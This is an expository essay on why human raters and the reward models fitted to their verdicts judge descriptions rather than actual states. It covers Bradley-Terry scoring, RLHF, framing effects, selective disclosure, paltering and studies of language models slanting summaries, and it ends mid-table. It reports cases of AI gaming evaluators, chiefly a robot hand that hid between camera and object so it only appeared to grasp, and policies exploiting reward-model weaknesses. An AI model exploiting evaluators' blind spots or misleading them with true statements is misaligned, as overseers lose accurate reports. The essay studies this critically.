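# Raters judge descriptions of world states, not the states themselves

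## States, descriptions, verdicts and the classifiers trained on them

A classifier of good and bad outcomes is a program that takes in an account of a situation and returns a score for how good the situation is. AI developers build these classifiers by collecting people's judgments and fitting a statistical model to them. The people rarely see the situation itself. They judge an account of it, such as an answer, a video clip, a log or a set of figures. If the account omits or distorts something that matters, their judgments can be wrong, and the classifier learns their mistakes. Developers then often use the classifier's scores as the target for training another system.

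A *state* is how things are in the world, or would be in an imagined outcome, whether or not anyone sees it. A *description* is the text, log, video, summary or set of figures that a judge receives in place of the state. A *rater* is a person who scores or compares descriptions to produce training data, and a *verdict* is the rater's score or choice. A *label* is a verdict stored as training data. A *reward model* is a classifier or scorer trained to predict verdicts and then used to train another model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, means training a model to score highly on human verdicts or on a reward model fitted to them.

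Suppose a landlord who lives abroad pays a decorator to fix a damp wall, and the decorator sends a photograph of the finished job. The decorator might have mended the gutter, let the plaster dry and then painted, or might have painted straight over the damp. The photograph shows the same clean white wall either way. The landlord could tell the difference by touching the wall, but has only the photograph, and so approves the job in both cases. A program trained on thousands of such approvals would learn what approved photographs look like, and a decorator whose pay depended on the program would earn no more for mending the gutter.

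### From comparisons to a score

Developers could ask raters for marks out of ten. More often they show two descriptions and ask which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method, give the practical reason: people find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. To turn the choices into numbers, most developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share the survey's title, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength. The probability that a judge picks item i over item j is then i's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives the usual form:

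P(i preferred to j) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If photograph i has a score of 2 and photograph j has a score of 1, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick i about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

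Training runs this calculation in reverse, from the recorded choices to the scores. An algorithm adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. It does this by computing a penalty for each pair, −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), and reducing the total. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose i and 1.31 if the rater chose j. If 73 raters in 100 chose i, i's score ends up about 1 higher than j's.

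The function r scores descriptions. In work on language models, the reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Its input is the text of a prompt and a response. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) groups reward models with the automatic metrics that researchers use to evaluate text, on the grounds that both are classifiers that take in generated content and output a goodness score. Neither has a separate input for the actual state of the world. The photographs of the landlord's two walls are identical, so r gives both the same score, and the formula predicts an even split between the cured wall and the painted-over one, no matter how many labels are collected.

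A score fitted to comparisons also has no natural zero, because it ranks descriptions against each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A developer who wants to know whether an answer is good, rather than better than another answer, has to add an anchor such as a threshold or use a different kind of label. Lambert describes one alternative, the outcome reward model, which learns from single answers marked 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. These labels fix the zero, but the model still reads only the text of the answer.

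A comparison label records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. The survey gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer, more cautious and more polite. A reward model has to infer from many other pairs which of these qualities mattered, and it may learn to favour length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and that they may favour a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

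*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model approximates human preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes. The comparisons come from more than one rater, and when raters have different preferences, the fitted score also depends on how the developer sampled and combined their comparisons.

### How the score trains another model

The method took its present shape in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

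- A policy (the field's word for the model in training) acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards higher predicted reward.
- The system picked pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and sent them to a rater, who could choose one, call them equally good, or declare them impossible to compare. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data.
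- A second algorithm refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the new scores went back to the policy.

The clips lasted one to two seconds. Contractors received one or two sentences of explanation for each task and took an average of three to five seconds to answer a query.

The method did well with this limited information. With 700 comparisons per task, it nearly matched a policy that had access to the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a rater's time. Human verdicts had an advantage in the driving game Enduro, where raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. This helped the policy past a stage where the game's own score gave it little feedback. The method did worse in the game Qbert, where the policy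 trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and his co-authors suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate. If they are right, the problem was the description the raters saw. The successes fit the same explanation, since a two-second clip shows most of what a rater needs to judge whether a robot has landed a backflip.

The rater watched a video, while the reward model took in the policy's observations and actions, which could include information that was not clear from the video. But the labels were verdicts on videos, so training pushed the reward model to predict what a person would say after watching the clip, even when it had extra information. With text, the rater and the reward model receive mostly the same input.

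For language models, Liu and his co-authors describe a pipeline of three stages. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on answers that people have written, so that it follows instructions at all. The developer then collects comparisons between the model's own answers and fits a reward model to them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. The quantity that this stage maximises is

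average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a policy optimized only for the score may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty limits this drift, but it carries no information about the state, so it cannot distinguish high-scoring answers that deserve their scores from those that do not.

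Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" and contrasted it with the actual objective of solving problems correctly (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of current training rests on human verdicts. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), which the company has since replaced, described human reviewers who evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In its model summaries of October 2026, Anthropic (2026) mentions "substantial post-training" towards the values in a written constitution, and user feedback as a possible part of the data, but does not state how much of the training uses human comparisons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate among its training data.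 Developers also take labels from AI judges and automatic checks. An AI judge that reads an answer is in the same position as a human rater, because it has only a description of the state to judge.

### The robot hand

The best-known early case of a verdict that didn't match the state comes from the same 2017 project. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items. Raters watched it on video and approved because its hand seemed to have closed on the object. The robot had actually placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it".

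A flat image from one camera gives poor information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. Raters approved clips that looked this way, and their approval became labels in the training data. The reward model learned to score such clips highly, and the reinforcement learning algorithm made the robot place its hand between the camera and the object more often, which may well be easier than grasping. The robot did not need any notion of an evaluator to learn this, although OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators".

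OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. The raters and the learning algorithm did not need to change, because raters could now see the gap that had been hidden in the old description.

The evidence for this case is an anecdote and an animation. The post does not report how many clips misled the raters or how long the behaviour lasted, and it concerns a simple robot that the researchers could examine at leisure. It does establish that raters can be misled even when they are honest and the task is easy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) later gave a formal account of raters who see only part of the state, and other researchers have looked for similar behaviour in language models after RLHF.

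### Where verdicts and states come apart

Some of the gap between verdicts and states is noise. Christiano and his colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the right choice is obvious. With this assumption, the 0.73 in the earlier example becomes 0.71, and no pair gets a probability above 0.95, however lopsided it is. These random errors average out as labels accumulate. The robot hand error was different because anyone watching from that camera was liable to make the same mistake. A thousand more labels from the same angle would only have reinforced it in the reward model.

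Wording can introduce errors that lean in one direction. The decorator can write that 90 per cent of the wall is dry or that 10 per cent is still damp. Both sentences convey the same fact, so if the landlord is happier with the first, the difference is a *framing effect*.

They can also enter through the choice of facts. The decorator photographs the wall that came out well and leaves out the one behind the wardrobe. This is *selective description*, and careful reading offers little protection against it because everything the decorator reports is true. The robot hand is also an example, although nobody intended to select anything. The camera angle hid the gap between the hand and the object.

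Some facts are missing from every description. If nobody has measured the moisture behind the plaster, the landlord won't learn it from a more neutral sentence or another photograph. The landlord can only guess from experience of walls and decorators, and the accuracy of the verdict depends on that guess.

Someone can usually check the actual state of a wall or a robot hand. No rater can inspect a *large-scale state*, meaning the situation of a whole society, world or future, so it is harder to tell whether a classifier trained in this way can judge one. A rater can read a few paragraphs about how people would live under some arrangement, or a table of incomes and life expectancies, and say whether the arrangement sounds good, and a reward model can learn to predict that answer. The white lines worked because somebody knew where the robot hand really was, but nobody can have that kind of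 knowledge about a society that does not exist yet.

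## How wording changes a rater's verdict on the same facts

Psychologists usually introduce framing effects with a problem about an epidemic, which comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease threatens to kill 600 people in the United States, and the reader has to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of participants read the options in terms of lives saved:

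- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

A second group read the same introduction, but with the options in terms of deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The average number of survivors is 200 in every case. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A, while only 22 per cent of the second group chose C.

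Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, avoiding risks to protect gains and taking risks to avoid losses. The word "saved" leads people to compare the outcome with 600 deaths, so A looks like a gain too good to gamble away. The word "die" leads them to compare it with no deaths, so C looks like accepting a certain loss.

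If a developer used these choices as labels and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to them, the first group's choices would put the certain programme about 0.94 above the gamble, and the second group's would put it about 1.27 below. Whichever programme is really better, at least one of these differences must reflect something other than the number of people who live and die.

### How well the result has held up

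Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem experiment with 6,271 participants, as part of a project that tested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples. In the problem's text, they replaced the United States with the country where each team worked and removed the word "Asian", which the original had used to describe the disease.

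Klein and colleagues found the effect again, at about half its original size. Cohen's d, a standard measure of the distance between two groups, was 0.60 (99 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original study. For groups of equal size whose choices split evenly overall, a d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The effect was statistically significant in the original direction in 86 per cent of the samples, and in the opposite direction in none.

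Klein and colleagues also found no more variation between samples than chance would produce, and no detectable difference between American and foreign samples or between laboratory and online ones. One sample was 1,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the result covers people who do work much like a rater's. FORRT's database of replications also lists, under the 1981 paper, a 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues, who found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

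Klein and colleagues also tested effects that come from the wording of the question instead of the description. In a 1941 survey, 62 per cent of Americans answered "no" when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Their replication found a much larger difference (d of 1.96 against 0.65). Refusing to allow something is arguably milder than forbidding it. Still, a developer who asks raters whether an answer is acceptable may get different labels from one who asks whether to reject it.

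The answer options can also matter. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when the options were mostly low figures than when they were mostly high ones. Participants seem to have taken the range of options as a clue to what is normal. The effect replicated at nearly its original size (d of 0.49 against 0.50).

### "At least 200"

The disease problem shows a mistake only if both groups understood the certain programme to have the same outcome. David Mandel argued that they may not have. People often use a bare number to mean "at least" that number. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" this way expects 200 to 600 survivors from programme A, while one who takes "400 people will die" this way expects 0 to 200 survivors from programme C. On this reading A is better than C, so people can sensibly choose the certain programme in the first version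 and refuse it in the second.

Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" to the options. With the original wording, 58 per cent of participants chose the certain option when it was described as 200 people being saved, and 26 per cent chose it when it was described as 400 people dying, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the shares were 59 and 43 per cent, a gap of 16 points. The gap was half as large, but Mandel had only about 38 people in each condition, and the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.293).

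Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people in each condition and reported the results in *Exactly*, a post on the methods blog Data Colada. They found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text (p < 0.001). Mandel's result also failed to replicate on the scale he had given more weight, which measured how strongly people preferred one option. They add that their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the problem in class each year with "exactly" included. Across two years and 250 students, 63 per cent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25 per cent chose it when it was described as 400 deaths.

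Mandel objected to the replication in a reply on his own website. The classroom figures are informal, and some readers probably do take "200" to mean "at least 200". But on these numbers the ambiguity can't be the main cause of the effect, since most of the gap remains when the wording is unambiguous.

### Scoring a single description

The disease problem is an example of *risky-choice framing*, in which wording changes whether people prefer a certain outcome or a gamble. Much rating work involves no gamble and is closer to *attribute framing*, in which wording changes how people judge one feature of one thing. The usual example is minced beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Simply Psychology's *Framing Effect*, a reference article that follows a 1998 classification by Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, describes attribute framing as the most consistent type. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing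 Effects and Rationality*, report that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they read about survival rather than mortality.

A rater who scores a single answer is in much the same position as the shopper with one packet of beef. Whether the rater reads that a plan reaches 90 per cent of households or that it misses 10 per cent can affect the mark, even with no second option to compare and no risk to weigh. Risky-choice framing becomes relevant when raters compare an answer that recommends a safe course of action with one that recommends an uncertain course, as they might with medical or financial advice.

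Asking raters to compare two descriptions usually doesn't remove the problem, because they rarely see the same facts worded two ways. Anyone who sees "75% lean" next to "25% fat" can work out that they match, but two answers to the same prompt usually differ in content as well as wording. A rater therefore sees one set of facts in favourable words and another in unfavourable ones. Suppose one decorator reports that a wall is 85 per cent dry and another reports that a similar wall is 10 per cent damp. The second wall is drier, but a landlord who reads quickly could easily prefer the first. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to favour the word "dry" over a drier wall.

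Most of the evidence for attribute framing comes from short descriptions with a single number. A long answer from a language model has many features, and its wording may bias a rater in several directions at once. The experiments therefore give firmer support for a bias in how people read individual claims than for any particular size of error in a full answer's score.

### Descriptions and probabilities

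A rater often has to judge how likely something is before judging how good it is. An answer that recommends a course of action is only as good as its chances of working, for instance. Wording affects these judgments too. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a theory of how in *Support Theory* (1994). On the usual view, a probability belongs to an event, and it stays the same however anyone describes the event. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they called hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that hypothesis A is true and not its alternative B is A's share of the total:

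P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The formula has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model, with support in place of strength.

"Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" refer to the same event. The second description *unpacks* the first into parts. Support theory predicts that unpacking generally increases support, because the list reminds people of possibilities that they would otherwise have passed over. Some made-up numbers show what follows:

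| How the question describes the two possibilities | Support for accident | Support for other causes | Judged probability of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unpacked | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Accident unpacked | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Other causes unpacked | 2 | 10 | 17% |

The facts of the death are the same in every row. According to Tversky and Koehler, their experiments confirmed that judged probability rises when the description unpacks the hypothesis in question and falls when it unpacks the alternative.

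The theory also predicts that the probabilities people give to two hypotheses will sum to 100 per cent, because the two shares in the formula make up the whole. With three or more hypotheses, the total can be higher. Suppose there are three possible causes, and each has a support of 3 when named, but any two have a joint support of only 4 when described as "something else". A person who considers each cause in turn will give it 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and the three answers will total 129 per cent. Tversky and Koehler call this subadditivity. They found it more pronounced when people judged the probability of a single case than when they judged frequencies, such as how many cases in a hundred.

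A longer list can therefore make the same claim more persuasive to raters. An answer that warns of "flooding, subsidence, a contractor going bankrupt or some other setback" can make failure seem likelier than one that warns of "a setback", though both warnings cover the same possibilities. Similarly, a writer can make success seem likelier by unpacking the ways a plan could succeed. Unlike selective description, which changes the facts a rater receives, unpacking leaves the event itself unchanged.

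### What the choice of words gives away

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offer another defence of the people in these experiments in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). They accept that both groups understood the literal facts but deny that both had the same information. Listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice between two descriptions even when the descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie say that frames have *information equivalence* only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from that choice. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the frames are equivalent in this stronger sense.

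People's word choices carry information beyond what the words literally state. McKenzie and Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to describe things in terms of whatever has increased relative to a reference point. In one of their demonstrations, participants were more likely to call a cup with liquid at the halfway mark "half empty" if it had started full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the cup was fuller before, although the words describe only the current level.

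A decorator who writes "90 per cent dry" may be comparing the wall with how wet it was last week, while one who writes "10 per cent damp" may be comparing it with how dry it ought to be by now. A landlord who is happier with the first report may be responding to a real difference in what the two decorators know. If so, reacting differently to the two reports is not a mistake.

This account fits attribute framing well, because a positive word plausibly signals that the speaker thinks the level is high for its kind. It explains less of what Tversky and Koehler found. They designed a test to rule out the possibility that participants took the unpacked categories as a hint from the researchers about what was likely. Each participant took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The researchers had not chosen the digit, so it could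 not hint at what was likely. The percentages for the different digits should have totaled no more than 100, but they totaled more.

To call a rater's verdict a mistake, one therefore has to show both that the two wordings are logically equivalent and that the choice between them gave the rater no useful clue. In a laboratory the researcher assigns the wording, so it carries no information about the disease or the beef. The participant usually doesn't know this and may treat the wording as a clue, a habit that works well in ordinary conversation. On Sher and McKenzie's account, that participant has reasoned sensibly from a false assumption about who picked the words and why.

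Inferring facts from a choice of wording is less reliable when the text comes from a model trained to score highly. When a person says a wall is "90 per cent dry", the phrase may be a clue that the wall is improving. If raters reward that phrase, training makes the model produce it more often, whether or not the wall is improving, and the phrase is no longer a useful clue. Raters who still trust it are no less reasonable than before, but they are now giving credit for a phrase when they label the text. Information leakage is therefore a weak reason for someone building a classifier of outcomes to trust those labels.

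### Telling raters about the source

Words about a description's source can affect a rater's verdict before the rater has read the description. Klein and colleagues found that people agreed more with a quotation when it was attributed to George Washington than when it was attributed to Osama bin Laden. The effect was modest (d = 0.32) and weaker outside the United States. The objection about information also applies here, since a reader can reasonably take the same words to mean different things from different speakers.

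Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran a similar test with language models. They recruited 162 paid participants in the United States through Prolific. Each person used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A landing page introduced the model by name and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants (the "matched" group) saw a description of their actual model. The "oversold" group saw a description of a stronger model from the same family, and the "undersold" group saw one of a weaker model. Morabito and colleagues call this framing, but they use the word more broadly than Tversky and Kahneman did, because two of the groups received false information.

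Participants used the model to recreate a target image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. They rated it before and after on two questionnaires. The averages before use were:

| | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The gap between oversold and undersold participants was 0.25 points on the first questionnaire (d = 0.43) and 0.67 on the second (d = 0.66). Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling the model. Oversold participants did not differ significantly from matched ones on either questionnaire. The paper's description of the procedure places the first questionnaires before the landing page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap, but the rest of the paper treats these ratings as a response to the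 page.

After use, undersold participants raised their ratings and oversold participants lowered theirs. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap did not fully close, but they report the changes in a chart without giving each group's average rating after use, so readers can't tell how large the remaining gap was. The groups also used different mixes of models, because nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest. Under the study's design, 36 of the 54 oversold participants used a model from the weakest tier, and 36 of the 54 undersold participants used one from the strongest.

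The researchers dealt with this by holding the model's true tier constant in a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. The further the pitch was from the truth, the more participants corrected their ratings. This is good evidence that the pitch set expectations, but weaker evidence that it still affected ratings at the end, since participants who forgot the landing page and judged only the model would produce the same pattern of corrections.

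The paper's main finding is about which factors were associated with the change in each person's ratings. The figures below are standardised coefficients, so a value of 0.47 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the factor went with a rating change that was 0.47 standard deviations higher.

| Factor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
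| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The first two rows are statistically significant (p < 0.001 throughout) and the last is not. GPT-5 graded the finished work and gave higher grades to work done with stronger models. The pitch had no detectable effect on the grades. However, people who did better work did not end up with a noticeably better opinion of the model.

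Two features of the measurements may exaggerate this contrast. First, GPT-5's grades correlated only weakly with those of human graders (0.30, about the same as between the humans themselves), and noise in a measure tends to pull its correlations with other measures towards zero. Second, expectations and impressions were both the same person's opinions of the same session, so they would probably correlate whatever was on the landing page. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two were measured on different scales at different times, and that participants' confidence in their own ability shows a similar pattern.

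The study also reports p-values without correcting for the number of tests, relying instead on the agreement between the two questionnaires. The gap in usefulness before use (p = 0.029) would not remain significant after a standard correction for even two tests. The gap in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after a correction for all six comparisons between groups. The participants were crowdworkers with approval rates of at least 98 per cent, who may differ from ordinary users of these models but are probably closer to paid raters. Everyone did the tasks in the same order within a single session, so the study can't show whether a pitch's influence fades over weeks of use.

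Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the models. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, because they did not analyse any leaderboard votes. It is easier to accept their advice that anyone who collects ratings should either hide which model produced the output or measure what raters expected. Hiding the name only helps if raters can't recognise the model from its writing.

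## How the choice of facts changes the verdict

A writer can change a verdict without slanting a single sentence, by deciding which facts to report. Suppose a decorator has finished work on a house, and six facts about the job matter to the landlord. The landlord would value them like this:

| Fact | Value to the landlord |
|---|---|
| The living room wall is dry | +3 |
| The gutter no longer leaks | +2 |
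| The new paint is washable | +1 |
| The job finished a week late | −1 |
| A window frame has a crack | −2 |
| The wall behind the wardrobe is still damp | −3 |

The values add up to zero, so the job is neither good nor bad overall. Suppose the decorator's report has room for three facts. There are 20 ways to choose three facts from six, so there are 20 true reports of the same house. A landlord who adds up only the values of the facts in the report will score the most flattering report +6 and the least flattering −6. Only two reports get the correct score of zero. One mentions the dry wall, the delay and the cracked frame, and the other mentions the gutter, the paint and the damp.

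If decorators picked their three facts at random, the scores would average zero. But a decorator who wants approval will always send the +6 report. A second decorator, whose house has the same three good points but three faults worth −3 each, will also send a +6 report, so the landlord will score the two houses equally. If the first decorator sends one of the balanced reports instead, the landlord will prefer the second house, which is worse. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to score reports of good news highly.

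### Why silence should count against the writer

The landlord in this example makes an obvious mistake by not asking what the decorator left out of a report that mentions only good news. Economists have a well-known argument that a reader who asks this question can get the whole truth, even from a writer who would rather hide it. Sanford Grossman published a version in 1981, and so did Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*, where buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

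Suppose a surveyor gives every finished wall a certificate with a grade from 1 to 5, and all five grades are equally common. The decorator can send the landlord the certificate or withhold it, but can't alter it. The landlord pays more when they expect a higher grade.

1. If no decorator sends a certificate, the landlord expects the average grade, which is 3. Decorators with a 4 or a 5 can do better than that by sending theirs, so they do.
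2. A missing certificate now means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. Decorators with a 3 therefore send theirs too.
3. A missing certificate now means a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so decorators with a 2 also send theirs.
4. Only the decorators with a 1 are left. The landlord can tell what their silence means, and they gain nothing from it.

Economists call this *unravelling*. The landlord ends up knowing every grade, although no rule requires disclosure. The steps don't have to happen one after another, because both sides can work through the reasoning in advance.

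The argument assumes that nobody can forge a certificate and that sending one costs nothing. It also assumes that the landlord knows what the decorators want, knows that every decorator has a certificate, and draws the right conclusion when one doesn't arrive. These conditions often don't hold in rating work.

A rater often doesn't know what the writer could have reported. Suppose the surveyor visits only half of the walls, chosen at random, and the landlord can't tell which. Decorators with a 3, 4 or 5 still send their certificates, but those with a 1 or a 2 can now withhold theirs, because the landlord can't distinguish them from decorators who never had one. The landlord expects each wall without a certificate to be about a 2.6, the average grade of those walls. This is correct on average, but too generous to the bad walls and slightly unfair to the ones the surveyor never visited. A rater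 has a similar problem when an answer about a medicine mentions no serious side effects. There may be none, or the model may have left them out, or it may have had no information about them. A rater who marked down every such answer would also penalise the ones that had nothing to add.

A length limit causes a different problem, because even an honest decorator has to leave out half the facts in the six-fact example. A sceptical landlord who knows that decorators always send their best three facts can work out that each missing fact is worth no more than +1. But the landlord still can't tell the house with one damp wall from the house with three serious faults, because both decorators send the same report.

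Finally, readers may not be sceptical enough about missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game between a sender with private information and an uninformed receiver who had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' choices and stated beliefs suggested that many thought too well of silent senders. If a landlord treats a missing certificate as a sign that the wall is average, the unravelling stops after the first step, and walls that deserve a 1 or a 2 get a 3.

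Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when participants did not get repeated feedback. Raters usually move on to the next item without learning what the last one left out, so they may score thousands of answers without the feedback that could teach them to be sceptical about omissions.

### Misleading with true statements

The landlord could ask whether any damp is left. The decorator could reply, "I had a dehumidifier running all week, and the living room wall is bone dry." Both statements are true, and the landlord will probably conclude that the damp has gone.

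This is *paltering*, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". The paper distinguishes it from lying by commission, which is saying something false, and from lying by omission, which is staying silent and letting a mistaken belief stand. Selective description is broader than paltering because it can happen by accident, as it did with the robot hand.

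Rogers and colleagues measured how paltering affects a listener's beliefs by having 80 students play the owner of a piece of land. Each student negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The students knew that the land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. They also knew that the buyer ran a housing firm, but not that the buyer planned a commercial development. When they asked about commercial development, the buyer told the truth, lied or paltered. The palter began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

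| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, with no statistically significant differences between the two. Before sellers learned the truth, they trusted the buyer about equally in all three conditions. Each condition had fewer than 30 sellers, but the gap between the honest answer and the palter is too large to be due to chance.

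Speakers and listeners judge paltering differently. In an online experiment about selling a used car, 71 per cent of participants chose to mislead the buyer when the misleading message was a palter, but only 55 per cent did when it was a lie, even though the lie gave them a better chance of earning a bonus. In another experiment, people who imagined paltering about a car rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7, while people who imagined being the buyer rated the same message at 2.49. Rogers and colleagues attribute this gap to speakers thinking about whether their statements were true while listeners think about the false impression. Participants rated themselves lower when the palter answered a direct question (2.74) than when they had volunteered it (3.41).

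In an online negotiation over land, the researchers told one group of buyers to answer the question about their plans directly and without lying. About 20 per cent of them paltered anyway.

The paper also includes a survey of 184 executives, 52 per cent of whom said that they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. This result needs more caution than the experiments. One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that she helped collect the data for this survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth did not know.

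A developer's instructions to raters can build in the speaker's point of view. A rater who checks an answer sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong with a palter, because each statement in it is true. The rater can notice the false impression only by knowing the fact that the answer avoids, and a rater who already knows that fact has less need of the answer. Researchers have also tested whether RLHF makes language models palter more.

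### How language models treat a fixed set of facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether omission is the main way in which language models' true descriptions mislead, as these examples might suggest. The study gave models a fixed set of facts and compared the summaries they wrote with and without an institution's goal in the prompt.

The test has 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields: finance, healthcare, education, law, public policy, media, business and the workplace. In each scenario, somebody has to make a decision, and an institution wants a particular outcome. Three facts favour the institution's goal and three count against it. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960 and rewrote the weak ones. The facts are invented, but the models had to treat them as true.

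Each model summarised the same facts under two prompts, with the facts in the same shuffled order and no labels showing which were favourable. Under the neutral prompt, the model had to write a concise summary to support the decision, using only the facts provided. The other prompt gave the model a role and a goal. For a health insurance plan, for example, the model was an enrolment specialist whose programme's goal was to sign up more families. This prompt contained no instruction to mislead anyone and no suggestions for reaching the goal.

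Giannouris and colleagues scored every summary in five ways and subtracted the neutral score from the score under the goal. A positive result means the summary moved in the institution's favour or, for specificity, lost more of the numbers. The table gives the results for 12 configurations of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, including some models both with and without a reasoning mode.

| Measure | How the score works | Lowest and highest change | Mean change |
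|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | −0.004 to 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Length of text on favourable facts minus length on adverse facts, divided by the two lengths together | −0.028 to 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Ordering | Share of favourable-adverse pairs in which the favourable fact comes first, with ties counting half, using only pairs found in both summaries | 0.035 to 0.171 | 0.106 |
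| Specificity | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary leaves out | −0.005 to 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Framing | Average over all mentions of a fact, scored 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it works against the goal | 0.146 to 0.305 | 0.202 |

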